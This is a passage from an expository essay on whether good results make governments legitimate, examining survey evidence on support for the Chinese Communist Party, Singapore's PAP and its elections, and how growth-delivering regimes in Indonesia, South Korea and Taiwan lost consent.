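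Neither issuing legal rules nor publishing them made a significant difference to approval and trust. Training officials to enforce the rules accurately raised both by about 0.15 standard deviations. Having officials explain their decisions to people who asked raised both by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a typical respondent from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Better results cannot explain these gains, because the outcomes did not change. People also accepted controls more readily when officials treated those affected with some respect, even when the controls were probably unpopular. However, the experiment measured reactions to short stories, and one courteous official may have a much smaller effect on real loyalty to the Party.

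### Legitimation, co-optation and repression

Results and fair procedure are two of several things that keep an authoritarian government in power. *The Three Pillars of Stability* (Gerschewski, 2013) groups them all under the pillars of legitimation, repression and co-optation. Legitimation means winning the population's consent, through performance as well as ideology, nationalism and tradition. A government can rely more heavily on one pillar when another weakens.

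The Chinese Communist Party presents itself as the force that ended a century of foreign humiliation, a story schools have emphasized especially since the early 1990s. Researchers disagree about how much this story adds to the Party's support. Zhao, for example, describes mass-based nationalism since Mao's time as weakly developed.

Birney found a strong link between traditional values and trust in central leaders. She measured these values through three questions that did not mention politics, about following customs, making one's parents proud and teaching children obedience. Predicted trust, on a scale from 0 to 3, was 2.27 for people with the lowest score on these values and 2.88 for people with the highest. Some of this difference may be politeness, since people brought up to defer to authority may hesitate to criticise leaders to an interviewer. But to the extent that the difference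 is sincere, it reflects support that results did not create. That support may also be declining, because younger generations trusted leaders less even after Birney allowed for education and values.

The Party co-opts people mainly through membership and careers. It has about 100 million members, and membership helps people get ahead in government and state-owned companies. Since the early 2000s it has also admitted private business owners, who might otherwise have become an independent source of opposition. A manager who owes her position to the Party may sincerely support it, and may say she does so because the system works, but her idea of "works" includes a personal benefit that most citizens do not receive.

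Gerschewski separates highly visible repression, such as the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, from less visible methods, such as censorship, surveillance and quiet police warnings. Dickson said in an interview with The Diplomat (*Bruce Dickson*, 2016) that fear of retaliation for criticising leaders had risen slightly between his surveys, while the number of people who said they never criticised leaders had risen much more. Fear was only weakly correlated with support for the regime.

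This is some evidence that fear does not produce most of the support, though frightened people may not admit to being frightened. Repression can also affect support without frightening the average citizen. If the police break up every independent organisation before it becomes well known, people never see rival leaders whose competence they could compare with the Party's. They may then sincerely prefer the present government to the disorder they imagine would replace it.

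### Control over what counts as a result

People can judge results such as their own wages or the wait at the local hospital for themselves, but they depend on others for information about national growth, average pollution or conditions abroad. In China the government controls most of this information, so it can win support by reporting better results even when its performance does not improve.

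Suppose two cities have equally dirty air, but officials in one announce that pollution has fallen, and residents there become more satisfied with both the air and the government. A researcher who surveyed both cities would find that people who think the air is cleaner support the government more. The announcement produced both opinions, but the researcher could easily attribute the support to cleaner air by mistake.

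Xiang and Neo (2024), in *Political Fact-checking and Its Effects on Public Attitudes*, tested this possibility with 2,186 people recruited online in June 2021. Some participants answered questions about the economy and others about air pollution. Within each topic, a control group read neutral information, another group also read a favourable claim from the government, and the rest read the claim followed by a correction.

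Both claims were real. One put China's official 2016 growth rate at 6.7% and praised the economy's momentum. The other reported that fine-particle pollution in Beijing had fallen by 4% in 2014, to an average of 85.9 micrograms per cubic metre. From the corrections, participants learned that economists had challenged the growth figures and that researchers at Peking University had measured the pollution at 98.57 micrograms, about 15% above the official figure. All participants then rated the issue and their support for the central government from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points higher each group's ratings were than the control group's.

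| | Government's claim only | Claim and correction |
|---|---|---|
| View of the economy | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| Support for the government (economy) | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| View of air quality | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Support for the government (air quality) | 9.6 | 7.0 |

The correction made people trust the official figures less, but much of the extra support remained. Xiang and Neo suggest that false information keeps influencing people's reasoning after they learn it is false. Another explanation they consider is that reading an official claim may remind respondents what a loyal citizen is supposed to say.

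The experiment lacked a group that read accurate good news. Participants who learned that the growth figure was doubtful still had reason to think the economy had grown, which may account for some of the support that remained. The correction's own effect on support is also uncertain, because it was 2.6 points on both topics, just short of statistical significance. People outside the Party responded more to the economic correction, and their support afterward no longer differed significantly from the control group's.

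Even so, the favourable claims alone raised support by seven to ten points within minutes, though nothing in participants' lives had changed. If a government can raise support this way whenever it publishes statistics, the correlation between perceived performance and support is weak evidence of how much support its real performance would earn.

### The end of zero-Covid

The government's strict Covid policy was a severe test of Zhao's warning. Officials had presented China's low death toll in 2020 and 2021 as proof that its system protected people better than Western democracies did. In 2022 the more infectious Omicron variant made the policy much more expensive, and cities repeatedly confined residents to their homes. According to Foreign Affairs' *Xi's Law and Order* (2023), official economic growth slowed to 3% that year, and the real figure was probably lower. The essay calls the economy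 a grave political liability for the Party, perhaps for the first time since reform began in 1978.

On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi, in the north-west, killed at least ten people. Many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had stopped residents from escaping, which officials denied. Within days people were protesting in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, often holding up blank sheets of paper to represent what they could not say. Most wanted an end to lockdowns, but some in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping and the Party to give up power. Police dispersed the crowds and detained protesters. On 7 December the government dropped most of its restrictions.

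Zhao's theory fits part of this sequence. A failed promise produced sudden open dissent, and the leadership abandoned a policy it had defended for almost three years. But the protests were probably not the only reason for the reversal, since the virus was already spreading out of control and local governments were running short of money. The crisis also never came close to threatening the regime.

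Kuran's model of hidden opposition is consistent with two explanations for why the protests stopped there. Most people may have objected only to the lockdowns, so few had a reason to protest once the restrictions ended. Or many may have wanted more, but the police acted before enough of them had seen others join in. The government used both concession and repression within the same fortnight, so it is difficult to estimate what either would have achieved alone.

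### Falling optimism since the slowdown

Growth recovered from its low point in 2022, but a property slump and weak consumer spending continued. A series of surveys begun by the sociologist Martin Whyte shows how attitudes had changed by 2023. Whyte and his colleagues originally wanted to know why growing inequality had not provoked a revolt. Whyte and Im (2014) reported that in the earlier surveys, most Chinese people accepted the inequality around them and were optimistic about ordinary people's chances of getting ahead. Feng (2024), in *Perceptions of making it big have waned in China, survey shows*, quotes the economist Ren Mu's explanation that people cared little about inequality as long as they believed they could advance in absolute terms.

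*Getting Ahead in Today's China*, by Michael Alisky, Scott Rozelle and Whyte, compares national surveys from 2004, 2009 and 2014 with three from 2023. *Is It Me or the Economic System?*, by Mazzocco and Kennedy, gives the main figures.

| Share of respondents who | Earlier survey | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that effort is always rewarded in China | 62% (2004) | 28% |
| Disagreed that being rich or poor is a person's own responsibility | 25% (2004) | 48% |
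| Thought lack of ability an important cause of poverty | well over 60% (2014) | 31% |
| Thought lack of effort an important cause of poverty | well over 60% (2014) | 33% |

Unequal opportunity rose from fifth to first among the explanations for poverty, and an unfair economic structure rose from ninth to third. More people at every income level also said their family's economic situation had got worse. Inequality had stayed high but roughly steady for two decades, so it is unlikely to have caused the change by itself. Mazzocco and Kennedy suggest that people tolerate inequality while the economy is growing quickly and object to it when growth slows.

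The surveys used different methods, which makes them harder to compare. In each of the earlier rounds, interviewers questioned 2,500 to 3,300 people face to face. The 2023 rounds each reached 7,500 to 13,000 people online through the payment app Alipay, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese now more likely to blame being poor on inequality, unfair system*. The researchers weighted the answers by province, age, gender and education, but people may still complain more freely online than to an interviewer in person. There were also no rounds between 2014 and 2023, so it is unclear whether attitudes worsened gradually or collapsed during the lockdowns. Still, the change in method alone is unlikely to have halved the share who believe that effort is rewarded.

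The confidence people expressed in the joint American survey of 2025 seems to conflict with these findings. But they were judging mainly the national economy, and they depend heavily on official news for information about it. Whyte and his colleagues also asked about people's own families and chances in life, where people have more personal experience to set against propaganda. Confidence may also have recovered by 2025.

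### Whether support fell with the results

Belief in the fairness of China's economy fell sharply as results worsened. The effect on support for the regime is unknown, because Whyte and his colleagues asked about poverty, wealth and opportunity but not about support for the government, and the Ash Center's surveys and the list experiments all took place before the lockdowns of 2022.

People who blame the economic system may blame the Party that runs it, but they may also blame employers, local officials or well-connected neighbours. Before the slowdown, Whyte called inequality a "dormant" social volcano and thought popular anger at abuses of power was a greater danger to the regime. That view would fit Birney's finding that both corruption and economic hardship made people more willing to protest. In her 2012 survey, half the respondents said they would sign a petition, join a peaceful demonstration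 or take a complaint to a government office, and half of those said they would do all three.

However, willingness to protest is an imperfect measure of opposition to the regime. Many Chinese protesters demand unpaid wages or flats they have already paid for, and some appeal to Beijing against local officials. More protests of this kind would show that people have grievances and some hope of redress, and could even indicate trust in the central government.

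Alisky, Rozelle and Whyte do not consider the change in attitudes an imminent threat to political stability. Mazzocco and Kennedy expect quieter reactions, because openly challenging the system is risky. Some people do the minimum at work ("lying down"), and others avoid attention or leave. American officials stopped ten times as many Chinese migrants at the southern US border in 2023 as in 2022. Pessimistic households also spend and invest less, which slows growth further and makes it harder for the government to win back support through results.

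The calm since 2022 is therefore consistent with very different levels of sincere support. Citizens may have developed loyalty that outlasts a bad decade, which long success can produce under Lipset's theory. They may have lost that loyalty but see no safe alternative. Or they may still credit the government for the decades in which their families escaped poverty. Repeating one of the 2020 list experiments would show whether support had fallen, but not why, because censorship, nationalism and policing have also changed since then.

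## Singapore: a results-based government that still holds elections

Support for the Chinese government is hard to interpret because citizens cannot vote against it. Singapore's government also asks people to judge it by results, but Singaporeans can vote it out. The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed since 1959, winning every general election, but it faces opposition parties in secret ballots and sometimes loses seats. Singapore is therefore a mixed case for the argument from results, because its citizens have had both good results and a vote.

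### The record and the claim built on it

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong told Parliament that for more than 60 years Singaporeans had benefited from a government able to "plan ahead, take difficult decisions and deliver" (*PM Lawrence Wong on Government's Response to 2026 Review of Salaries*, 2026). He credited this record to the quality of the country's leaders, arguing that institutions are only as effective as the people who run them. The political theorist Daniel Bell has used Singapore as a model for similar reasons.

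Singapore's record is strong, with income per head among the highest in the world. According to Mothership's *Most S'poreans earn more than their parents did* (2026), the income gap has narrowed over the past decade, although Wong sees early signs that social mobility is slowing. Official figures in the Institute of Policy Studies' *IPS Post-Election Survey 2025* (2025) show that about 77% of residents live in flats built by the state housing board. Most of these households own their flat on a long lease. Experts and business people have rated Singapore among the least corrupt countries for decades.

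Singaporeans rate their government higher on security than on living costs and ministers' pay. In *Governance and GE 2025 Outcomes*, Mathew, Tay and Teo (2025) asked 2,872 citizens after the 2025 election to rate the government's performance on 28 issues, from 1 to 9. Defence scored 7.16 and law and order 7.05, but housing affordability scored 4.97, ministers' salaries 4.85 and the cost of living 4.64.

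### Ministers' pay and recruitment

The salaries are unpopular because they are among the highest of any government. The formula takes the median income of the 1,000 highest-earning citizens and subtracts 40% to reflect the ethos of public service. Tabla's *Ministerial Pay to Rise By Up To 9 per cent* reports that this median is now slightly over S$3 million, which sets the benchmark for an entry-level minister at S$1.8 million (about US$1.4 million). Ministers' pay will rise gradually towards the benchmark from the present S$1.1 million, starting with an increase of up to 9% on 15 October 2026. The prime minister's salary will rise from S$2.2 million to S$3.6 million, and Wong has promised to donate the increase for five years. Kok and Yong (2026) write in *Singapore PM's annual salary to rise 64% to $2.85 million* that high pay is meant to attract talent and deter corruption.

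About 35% of a minister's pay varies with performance. One part is a National Bonus, which depends equally on four indicators: unemployment, real economic growth, and real income growth for the median citizen and for earners at the 20th percentile. The prime minister decides the individual bonuses himself. The scheme applies performance legitimacy to ministers' pay, so somebody has to choose which results count. In The Straits Times' *MPs suggest tweaking benchmarks, adjusting variable component of ministers' salaries*, the nominated MP Kenneth Goh objects that all four indicators measure how the country is doing now, while problems such as an ageing population and climate change develop over decades.

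The state looks for talent early, giving outstanding school-leavers scholarships to leading universities in return for several years of public service. Some of these scholars later enter politics. The PAP interviews potential candidates over tea, asks them to write about themselves, and has also used psychological tests. Even so, Wong said that before the 2025 election he had approached several of the most senior civil servants and a number of chief executives, but all had refused. Pritam Singh, who leads the opposition Workers' Party, doubts that money is the obstacle. Ministers must first win election as MPs, and CNA's *WP chief Pritam Singh supports MP allowance increase* reports his suggestion that some executives would not take up grassroots politics at any price.

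Wong defended that requirement indirectly. He praised Singapore's civil servants but said they "cannot and should not make" some decisions, such as how much to tax today and how much to leave for future generations, because these are choices about values and interests. So the head of perhaps the world's most admired results-based government does not claim that expertise alone entitles anyone to govern.

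### What the party gains from elections

*Authoritarian Elections* (2024) cites a count in which more than 80% of authoritarian regimes held elections for a legislature or an executive. Researchers disagree about whether Singapore is authoritarian, but research on why such regimes hold elections helps explain the PAP's behaviour.

Elections provide information about discontent because voters can oppose the government in secret, which is much safer than criticising it to an interviewer. Election results can also be used to check surveys, which is not possible in China. Among Mathew and colleagues' respondents who said how they had voted, 67.2% named the PAP, and its actual share was 65.6%. The 1.6-point gap suggests little preference falsification, but 41.5% of respondents did not answer the question, and some of them may have been hiding an opposition vote.

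General elections happen only every few years, so the party also gathers information in other ways. Ong (2015), in *Complementary Institutions in Authoritarian Regimes*, studied the Meet-the-People Sessions at which MPs hear residents' problems. He argues that they supply everyday information about grievances and help entrench the regime, and he does not regard them as democratic representation. An unelected government could hold similar sessions. But a resident who asks an MP for help with a flat has a reason to stay polite, and the sessions are less suited than elections to showing how many people want a different government.

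Victory also gives the party a public mandate. Wong called the 2025 result a clear signal of trust and confidence, according to *Singaporeans have entrusted the PAP with a strong mandate* (2025) in Petir, the party's own magazine. Morgenbesser argues in *The autocratic mandate* that this kind of legitimation stabilises the regime together with targeted co-optation and mild repression, the same three pillars that support the Chinese government.

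A survey experiment in Russia suggests that an electoral mandate affects some people's trust in the government more than others'. FREE Policy Briefs' *Do Election Results Shape Legitimacy Perceptions in Autocracy?* (2026) reports that news of high turnout increased trust and news of low turnout reduced it. The effects came from government supporters and people who believed the elections were honest. Voting is compulsory in Singapore, so turnout there is weaker evidence of a mandate than the PAP's share of the vote.

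Elections also discipline the party. Its MPs must keep in touch with their districts, and the leadership replaces some of them at each election, which makes room for new recruits and prevents anyone from treating a seat as a job for life. The leadership also learns from bad local results which of its MPs and ministers voters dislike.

These benefits depend on a reasonably honest count. In *The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box*, Higashijima argues that a rigged election loses much of its value to the ruler, but a very clean one makes a big win harder. Rulers who can win support by distributing economic benefits, he argues, have less need to cheat. The PAP fits this description well, since it has housing, jobs and services to offer. In the 1990s it went further and told voters that districts that elected the opposition would wait longer for improvements to their estates. A vote cast under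 that pressure is partly a judgement on the government's results and partly a way to secure those improvements.

Elections give citizens a legal way to remove the government. In *PM Lawrence Wong's Wrap-up Speech on Government's Response*, Wong (2026) said that if his team fell short, "Singaporeans can choose another team to govern", and called this the final accountability in the system. How much accountability elections provide depends on whether the opposition has a realistic chance of winning.

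### The limits on competition

Most MPs represent group constituencies, in which parties compete with teams of four or five candidates and the winning team takes every seat. The government introduced them in 1988 to guarantee seats for ethnic minorities, since each team must include at least one minority candidate. They also make it harder for a small party to gain its first seats. If the opposition had 55% support in two districts and 35% in three others of the same size, it would win two of the five seats in separate contests, but with the districts combined into one group constituency, it would have 43% support and win none. Group constituencies also let the PAP place a newcomer on a team led by a popular minister. Goh Chok Tong, a former prime minister, said in 2006 that many able young people would not risk their careers without a good chance of winning their first election.

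The prime minister appoints a committee of officials to redraw constituency boundaries before each election. In 2025 the committee published its map in March and the country voted on 3 May, so opposition parties had less than two months to adjust. They left one group constituency uncontested, which gave the PAP five seats without a vote (Abdul Aziz, *Singapore GE2025*, 2025).

PAP leaders have also sued opponents for defamation and won large damages. Two opposition politicians, J. B. Jeyaretnam and Chee Soon Juan, went bankrupt when they could not pay, which barred them from standing for Parliament. The leaders say they have to answer false accusations of corruption or lose the public's trust. Under a 2019 law on online falsehoods, ministers can order people and websites to publish corrections or remove false statements of fact. The person affected can appeal to a court, but only after asking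 the minister to cancel the order. The law covers claims about the government's performance, so it gives ministers some control over the evidence voters use to judge them, though far less than Chinese officials have.

Democratic Audit's *Elections without democracy* (2017) argues that the ruling parties of Singapore and Malaysia restricted competition and also taught voters to judge politicians by short-term practical benefits rather than by programmes or ideas. Judging politicians this way gives an advantage to the party that controls the budget.

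These limits make defeat unlikely but not impossible. In May 2018, five months after that article appeared, Malaysians voted out the coalition that had governed them since independence in 1957. A huge corruption scandal had weakened it, and a former prime minister had joined the opposition, neither of which has happened in Singapore. Still, Malaysia shows that voters can remove a government even in a biased election. Singapore's winner-takes-all seats could also hurt the PAP, because a party with evenly spread support loses seats very quickly once it falls below half the vote in most districts.

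### Four elections, 2011 to 2025

The table shows the PAP's results alongside the share of Institute of Policy Studies respondents who agreed that the election system is fair to all parties.

| Election | PAP vote | PAP seats | Share of seats | Agreed the system is fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 60.1% | 81 of 87 | 93% | 61% |
| 2015 | 69.9% | 83 of 89 | 93% | 79% |
| 2020 | 61.2% | 83 of 93 | 89% | 67% |
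| 2025 | 65.6% | 87 of 97 | 90% | 51% |

In 2011 the PAP won its lowest share of the vote since independence, though the result would have been a landslide in most other countries. The party also lost a group constituency for the first time, and the foreign minister, who led its team there, lost his seat. Voters had complained about expensive housing, crowded trains, immigration and ministers' pay.

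The government responded on all four. It built many more flats, expanded public transport and tightened the rules on hiring foreign workers. It also cut ministers' salaries by more than a third. The new levels, listed in the Public Service Division's *Composition of Revised Salaries for Political Appointment Holders under the New Framework*, stayed in place for 15 years. Later the government added health subsidies for older citizens and health insurance for everyone. In 2015 the PAP's vote share rose by almost ten percentage points.

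This sequence is the best evidence that elections improve the government's performance, because a lower share of the vote and the loss of one group constituency were enough to change policy while the party remained safely in power. But the recovery had other causes too, including the death of Lee Kuan Yew, the country's first prime minister, in March 2015 and the celebration of 50 years of independence that year. Some of the restrictions on foreign labour also predated the 2011 election.

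In 2020, during the pandemic, the PAP lost most of what it had gained, and the Workers' Party won ten seats. The government then gave Singh the official title of Leader of the Opposition, with extra staff and resources. The PAP recovered again in 2025, as the United States was raising tariffs around the world. Analysts quoted in Raguraman and Chelvan's *GE2025* described a flight to safety based on the government's record, including its handling of Covid-19. That explanation is plausible, but fear alone can't account for the result, because the PAP did badly in 2020, during a worse crisis.

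Mathew and colleagues found that satisfaction had risen between 2015 and 2025 on 24 of the 28 issues, most of all for the trains. Yet the PAP's share of the vote was four points lower in 2025 than in 2015. Differences between the samples may explain part of this mismatch, but it also suggests that some people who thought the government was performing better still wanted a stronger opposition.

### The Iswaran case

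Satisfaction fell on three issues between 2015 and 2025, and it fell most on prevention of corruption, from 6.86 to 6.56. During that period a minister went to prison. S. Iswaran, the transport minister, had accepted gifts worth about S$400,000 from businessmen, including theatre and football tickets and a trip by private jet. According to CNA's *Opposition parties criticise ministerial pay hike*, prosecutors first charged him with corruption, but he pleaded guilty to four counts of obtaining valuable items as a public servant and one of obstructing justice. In October 2024 a judge sentenced him to 12 months in prison.

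The case of Iswaran, who was earning around a million dollars a year, damages the argument that high pay keeps ministers honest, as the opposition Singapore Democratic Party pointed out during the 2026 pay debate. It does less damage to the broader claim that the government is clean, because the state's own anti-corruption bureau investigated a serving minister and the courts jailed him. But the bureau reports to the prime minister, so its independence rests partly on whether he lets it proceed. One prosecution also can't show how many other cases went undetected. Voters did not punish the PAP, whose vote rose in the election seven months after the sentence.

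### Whether Singaporeans value results or elections

Singaporeans put results first when asked what matters to them in an election. In the Institute of Policy Studies' 2025 survey, 74% called the cost of living a very important election issue, 69% said the same of good and efficient government, and only 46% said so of checks and balances in Parliament. The institute's *IPS Forum on Singaporeans' Political Attitudes Report* also reports that respondents associate democracy with procedures, good outcomes and good governance far more than with civil and political rights.

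But most Singaporeans do not want to exchange elections for results. In a 2023 survey of about 1,000 citizens, described in Mothership's *Over 80% of S'poreans satisfied with how democracy works in S'pore* (2024), researchers asked about three proposals: replacing Parliament and elections with decisions by experts, replacing elections with a strong leader, and allowing only one party. Between 72% and 74% rejected each one. The respondents had lived for decades under highly educated officials with a good record, so bad government by experts does not explain why they rejected rule by experts.

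In a 2022 telephone survey, by contrast, 50% of respondents preferred a strong leader and 48% a democratic form of government, according to Mothership's *Singaporeans prefer strong leader over democratic government* (2023). This result may be compatible with the previous finding, because the question did not mention abolishing elections, and a respondent could want a forceful leader whom voters can still remove.

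In the 2025 survey, 74% of respondents said it was important to have elected opposition members in Parliament, and 39% said they would like the governing party to change every now and then, against 24% who disagreed. Some people evidently value the possibility of change even while they keep re-electing the PAP. The researchers weighted the online sample by age, but 97% of respondents answered in English, so the survey probably under-represents less educated voters, who support the party more strongly than average. The survey also offered an explicit "neutral" option for the first time, which accounts for much of the fall in the share who called the election system fair. The share who called it unfair was slightly lower than in 2020.

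### Endorsing results, or results that voters can punish

Before 2011 the PAP had regular sessions with residents, an able civil service and strong reasons to listen, but it still needed an electoral setback to change course as far as it did. One reading of Singapore's record is that citizens endorse results and elections merely register their approval. If so, a ruler whom nobody could vote out might expect similar support for as long as it performed equally well, but it would need another way to learn what was going wrong.

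The other reading is that Singaporeans trust the PAP partly because they can punish it at elections. Voters can give the party great freedom between elections, and accept an unpopular tax or very high ministerial salaries, because they know they can reconsider at the next one. Without the vote, the same record might not earn the same trust, because citizens would have no remedy if the government later performed badly or began to define success in its own favour.

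Election results fit both readings, because voters have never had to choose between the PAP's performance and the right to remove it. The 2023 survey favours the second reading, since respondents considered something close to that choice and nearly three quarters kept the elections. Their choice was hypothetical, and they might answer differently if elections began to produce bad governments. Still, Singapore's experience so far gives little reason to think that people who approve of a results-based government would accept an AI decision-maker they could not remove.

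## Indonesia, South Korea and Taiwan: how governments that delivered growth lost consent

Singapore's voters could always legally vote out the party that governed them while they grew rich. Indonesians under President Suharto, South Koreans under their generals and Taiwanese under martial law had no such option, although their economies also grew quickly for decades. All three countries now elect their leaders. Suharto lost power during an economic disaster, while the governments of South Korea and Taiwan gave up authoritarian rule during booms.

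The American political scientist Samuel Huntington offered an explanation for both outcomes. *Democracy's Third Wave* (Huntington, 1991) lists five causes of the spread of democracy that began in southern Europe in the 1970s. The first was that authoritarian governments struggled to justify themselves once democratic values were widely accepted, and so came to depend on successful performance. In his book *The Third Wave*, he called their problem the performance dilemma. A government that justifies itself by results loses its justification when the results are poor. Success also weakens it, because a general who took power to end poverty has less reason to stay once he has ended it, and prosperous people begin to want other things. In a democracy, Huntington argued, voters can reject the rulers and keep the system, because its legitimacy comes from the procedure for choosing them. Without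 such a procedure, people who lose faith in the ruler have little reason to support the regime.

### Suharto's Indonesia

Suharto took control of Indonesia in 1966, during a campaign in which the army and its allies killed at least half a million suspected communists. He inherited hyperinflation and widespread hunger. Over the next three decades the economy grew by about 7% a year, and the official poverty rate fell from 40% in 1976 to 11% in 1996. The national assembly named him "Father of Development". His government held regular elections but allowed only three parties, kept party organisers out of villages between campaigns, and expected civil servants to support its own party, Golkar. In May 1997 Golkar won 74.5% of the vote.

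Two months later a currency crisis spread from Thailand. Indonesian companies had borrowed heavily in dollars, and few had protected themselves against a fall in the rupiah. It fell from about 2,400 to the dollar in July 1997 to a low of about 16,000 in January 1998, so a debt of US$1 million grew from about 2.4 billion rupiah to 16 billion. In 1998 the economy shrank by 13%, consumer prices rose by nearly 60% and food prices roughly doubled.

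The International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to lend to Indonesia in October 1997, but the closure of 16 banks under its programme set off runs on others. In March 1998 the national assembly, full of Suharto's appointees and allies, gave him a seventh term without an opponent. On 4 May the government raised the price of petrol by about 70% to reduce subsidies, and riots broke out in Medan. On 12 May security forces shot dead four students at a university in Jakarta. More than 1,000 people died in the riots that followed, many of them trapped in burning shopping centres, and mobs attacked the ethnic Chinese minority. Students then occupied the parliament, whose speaker, a long-standing loyalist, asked Suharto to step down. Suharto resigned on 21 May, after fourteen ministers refused to join a new cabinet.

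Golkar's share of the vote fell from 74.5% to 22% in June 1999, at Indonesia's first free election since 1955. Some of the earlier vote had come from pressure, so the drop exaggerates how many people changed their minds. But it suggests that little diffuse support, Easton's term for loyalty that outlasts bad results, had built up in thirty years.

Suharto had given Indonesians few reasons for such loyalty. He had kept parties and other organisations too weak for people to feel that the political system belonged to them. He had claimed the country's development as his own achievement, so he could not easily blame others when it stopped. Many officers, officials and business owners supported him in return for contracts and licences, and the crisis left him with far fewer to give. Weber's warning about staff who serve only for pay fits the ministers of May 1998. Suharto's seventh term also removed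 any hope of replacing him in the ordinary way.

Some people still admire Suharto's economic record. In November 2025 President Prabowo Subianto, his former son-in-law, declared him a national hero despite protests from human rights groups. But people can be grateful for past growth without wanting the system that produced it, and Indonesians still elect their presidents.

### South Korea in June 1987

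General Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961. Income per head rose from about US$100 that year to more than US$3,000 in 1987, but electoral support for the government never closely tracked growth. In 1971 Park won a presidential election with 53% against 45% for the opposition's Kim Dae-jung, and the next year he abolished direct presidential elections. In 1978, with the economy growing by about 10%, the main opposition party won slightly more votes than Park's party in a legislative election. Park's intelligence chief shot him dead in 1979. Another general, Chun Doo-hwan, then took over, and in May 1980 his troops crushed an uprising in Gwangju, killing around 200 people by the official count and more by other estimates.

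Growth in South Korea enlarged the groups most likely to object. The number of university students more than doubled in the first half of the 1980s, and the cities filled with educated office workers who had savings but no say in choosing the president. In January 1987 police tortured a student to death and tried to hide it. In April President Chun Doo-hwan ended talks on a new constitution, so an electoral college his party could control would choose his successor. Protests began across the country on 10 June, the day the party nominated Roh Tae-woo, another former general. Office workers joined the students, and by the organisers' count more than a million people marched on 26 June. Three days later Roh accepted direct presidential elections.

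The economy grew by more than 10% that year, so economic failure cannot explain the protests. But growth was not the only cause. The United States urged Chun not to send in the army, bloodshed would have endangered the 1988 Seoul Olympics, and Filipinos had driven out their own dictator the year before. Many Koreans had hated Chun since Gwangju, so he may never have had much consent to lose. South Korea is therefore good evidence that rapid growth does not secure consent, but weaker evidence that growth destroys it.

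### Taiwan from martial law to the 1996 election

The Kuomintang governed China until the communists defeated it in 1949. It then retreated to Taiwan, which it ruled under martial law while still claiming to be the government of all China. Legislators elected by mainland voters in the late 1940s kept their seats for more than forty years, on the grounds that new elections could not be held on the mainland. The party's claim to govern all China became much harder to maintain after the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing in 1971 and the United States recognised Beijing in 1979. The party could also justify its rule by pointing to prosperity, since the economy was growing by about 9% a year.

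Much of that growth came from small family firms. Many of their owners belonged to the majority whose families had lived on the island long before 1949, and whom the Kuomintang had largely kept out of senior national posts. These owners did not depend on the party for a living, and they illustrate Lipset's point that growth creates groups who then demand a say. In September 1986 opposition politicians illegally founded the Democratic Progressive Party. President Chiang Ching-kuo chose not to arrest them, and he ended martial law in July 1987. Under his successor, Lee Teng-hui, the mainland legislators retired in 1991 and voters elected an entirely new legislature in 1992. In March 1996, while China fired missiles into nearby waters, Lee won Taiwan's first direct presidential election with 54% of the vote.

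The Kuomintang won free elections and held the presidency until 2000, so enough voters approved of its record to keep it in office. But their approval had not meant that they accepted its right to rule without free elections. A survey in Taiwan in 1985 might well have found high satisfaction with the government, and someone who believed that good results make a government legitimate could easily have mistaken that satisfaction for consent to the political system.

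Prosperity may also change what people think makes a government legitimate. The Strategist's *The dictator's two dilemmas* describes surveys in which people with traditional values considered their regime more legitimate in all but two of the countries covered, while people with liberal democratic values were more critical of their government. If schooling and city life move people from the first group to the second, a government that modernises the country reduces its own support. But the surveys compared different people at one time, so they cannot show that individuals changed their minds as they became richer.

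### Growth, popularity and survival

Three countries are too few to show how often either route occurs. *The Popularity of Authoritarian Leaders* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) used Gallup polls from more than 140 countries between 2006 and 2016. It found that economic performance affects leaders' popularity in autocracies and democracies alike. In both, when the share of people who rated the economy good or excellent was ten percentage points higher, approval of the leadership was about 3.5 points higher, after controlling for the previous year's approval.

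Guriev and Treisman also divided people's economic opinions into the part that objective indicators could explain and the remaining misperceptions. In democracies and in milder autocracies, which rely more on controlling information than on violence, both parts raised approval. In the most violent dictatorships, only the misperceptions had a clear effect. Results and mistaken beliefs about results therefore both create some support for unelected leaders. China was not among the 51 non-democracies in this analysis, and the question measured approval of current leaders, which is specific support.

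Treisman (2014) found in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* that faster growth helps rulers of all kinds stay in office, but higher income makes democracy more likely 10 to 20 years later, usually after the ruler has gone. Spain's income per head quadrupled under Francisco Franco without political reform, and the country became a democracy within a few years of his death. Treisman lists 21 dictators under whom income per head passed $6,000 in 1990 prices. In 16 cases, the country liberalised in the decade after the dictator left. The average gain over that decade was 8.1 points on a 21-point scale of democracy, compared with 1.1 for non-democracies in general.

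Chun and Chiang are both on the list. South Korea gained nine points under Chun and five in the following decade, and Taiwan gained six under Chiang and ten afterwards. In both countries, reform began within ten years of the previous leader's exit. This supports the second half of Huntington's dilemma, though success tends to help the individual ruler before it undermines the system.

The evidence on failure supports Huntington less well. Treisman found that economic downturns led to liberalisation in richer autocracies only when the downturn brought down the leader. In poorer ones, according to earlier work he cites, a crisis usually replaces one authoritarian regime with another. Indonesia was much poorer than South Korea or Taiwan, so democracy was far from the most likely outcome there.

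Democracies don't automatically survive bad times either. In *What Makes Democracies Endure?*, Przeworski and colleagues (1996) counted 224 political regimes in 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. Forty of the 101 democracies turned into dictatorships, and 50 of the 123 dictatorships turned into democracies, or about 40% of each. These shares don't account for how long each regime lasted, and they exclude coups that replaced one dictator with another. But growth was among the conditions that helped democracies last, so recessions endangered them too.

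Wealth protects democracies better than it protects dictatorships. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, found that affluence made existing democracies more stable, but that development did not make dictatorships more likely to democratise. Treisman (2019), in *Economic Development and Democracy*, disputes the second finding, using data back to 1820. He estimates that an authoritarian state with an income of $10,000 per head is 69 percentage points more likely to adopt competitive elections within twenty years than one with $1,000. The effect is close to zero over a single year, which may be why studies of shorter periods missed it. Treisman agrees with the first finding. He estimates that a democracy with an income of $2,000 per head has almost no chance of lasting another twenty years, while one with $10,000 is almost certain to.

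### Measuring legitimacy in 72 countries

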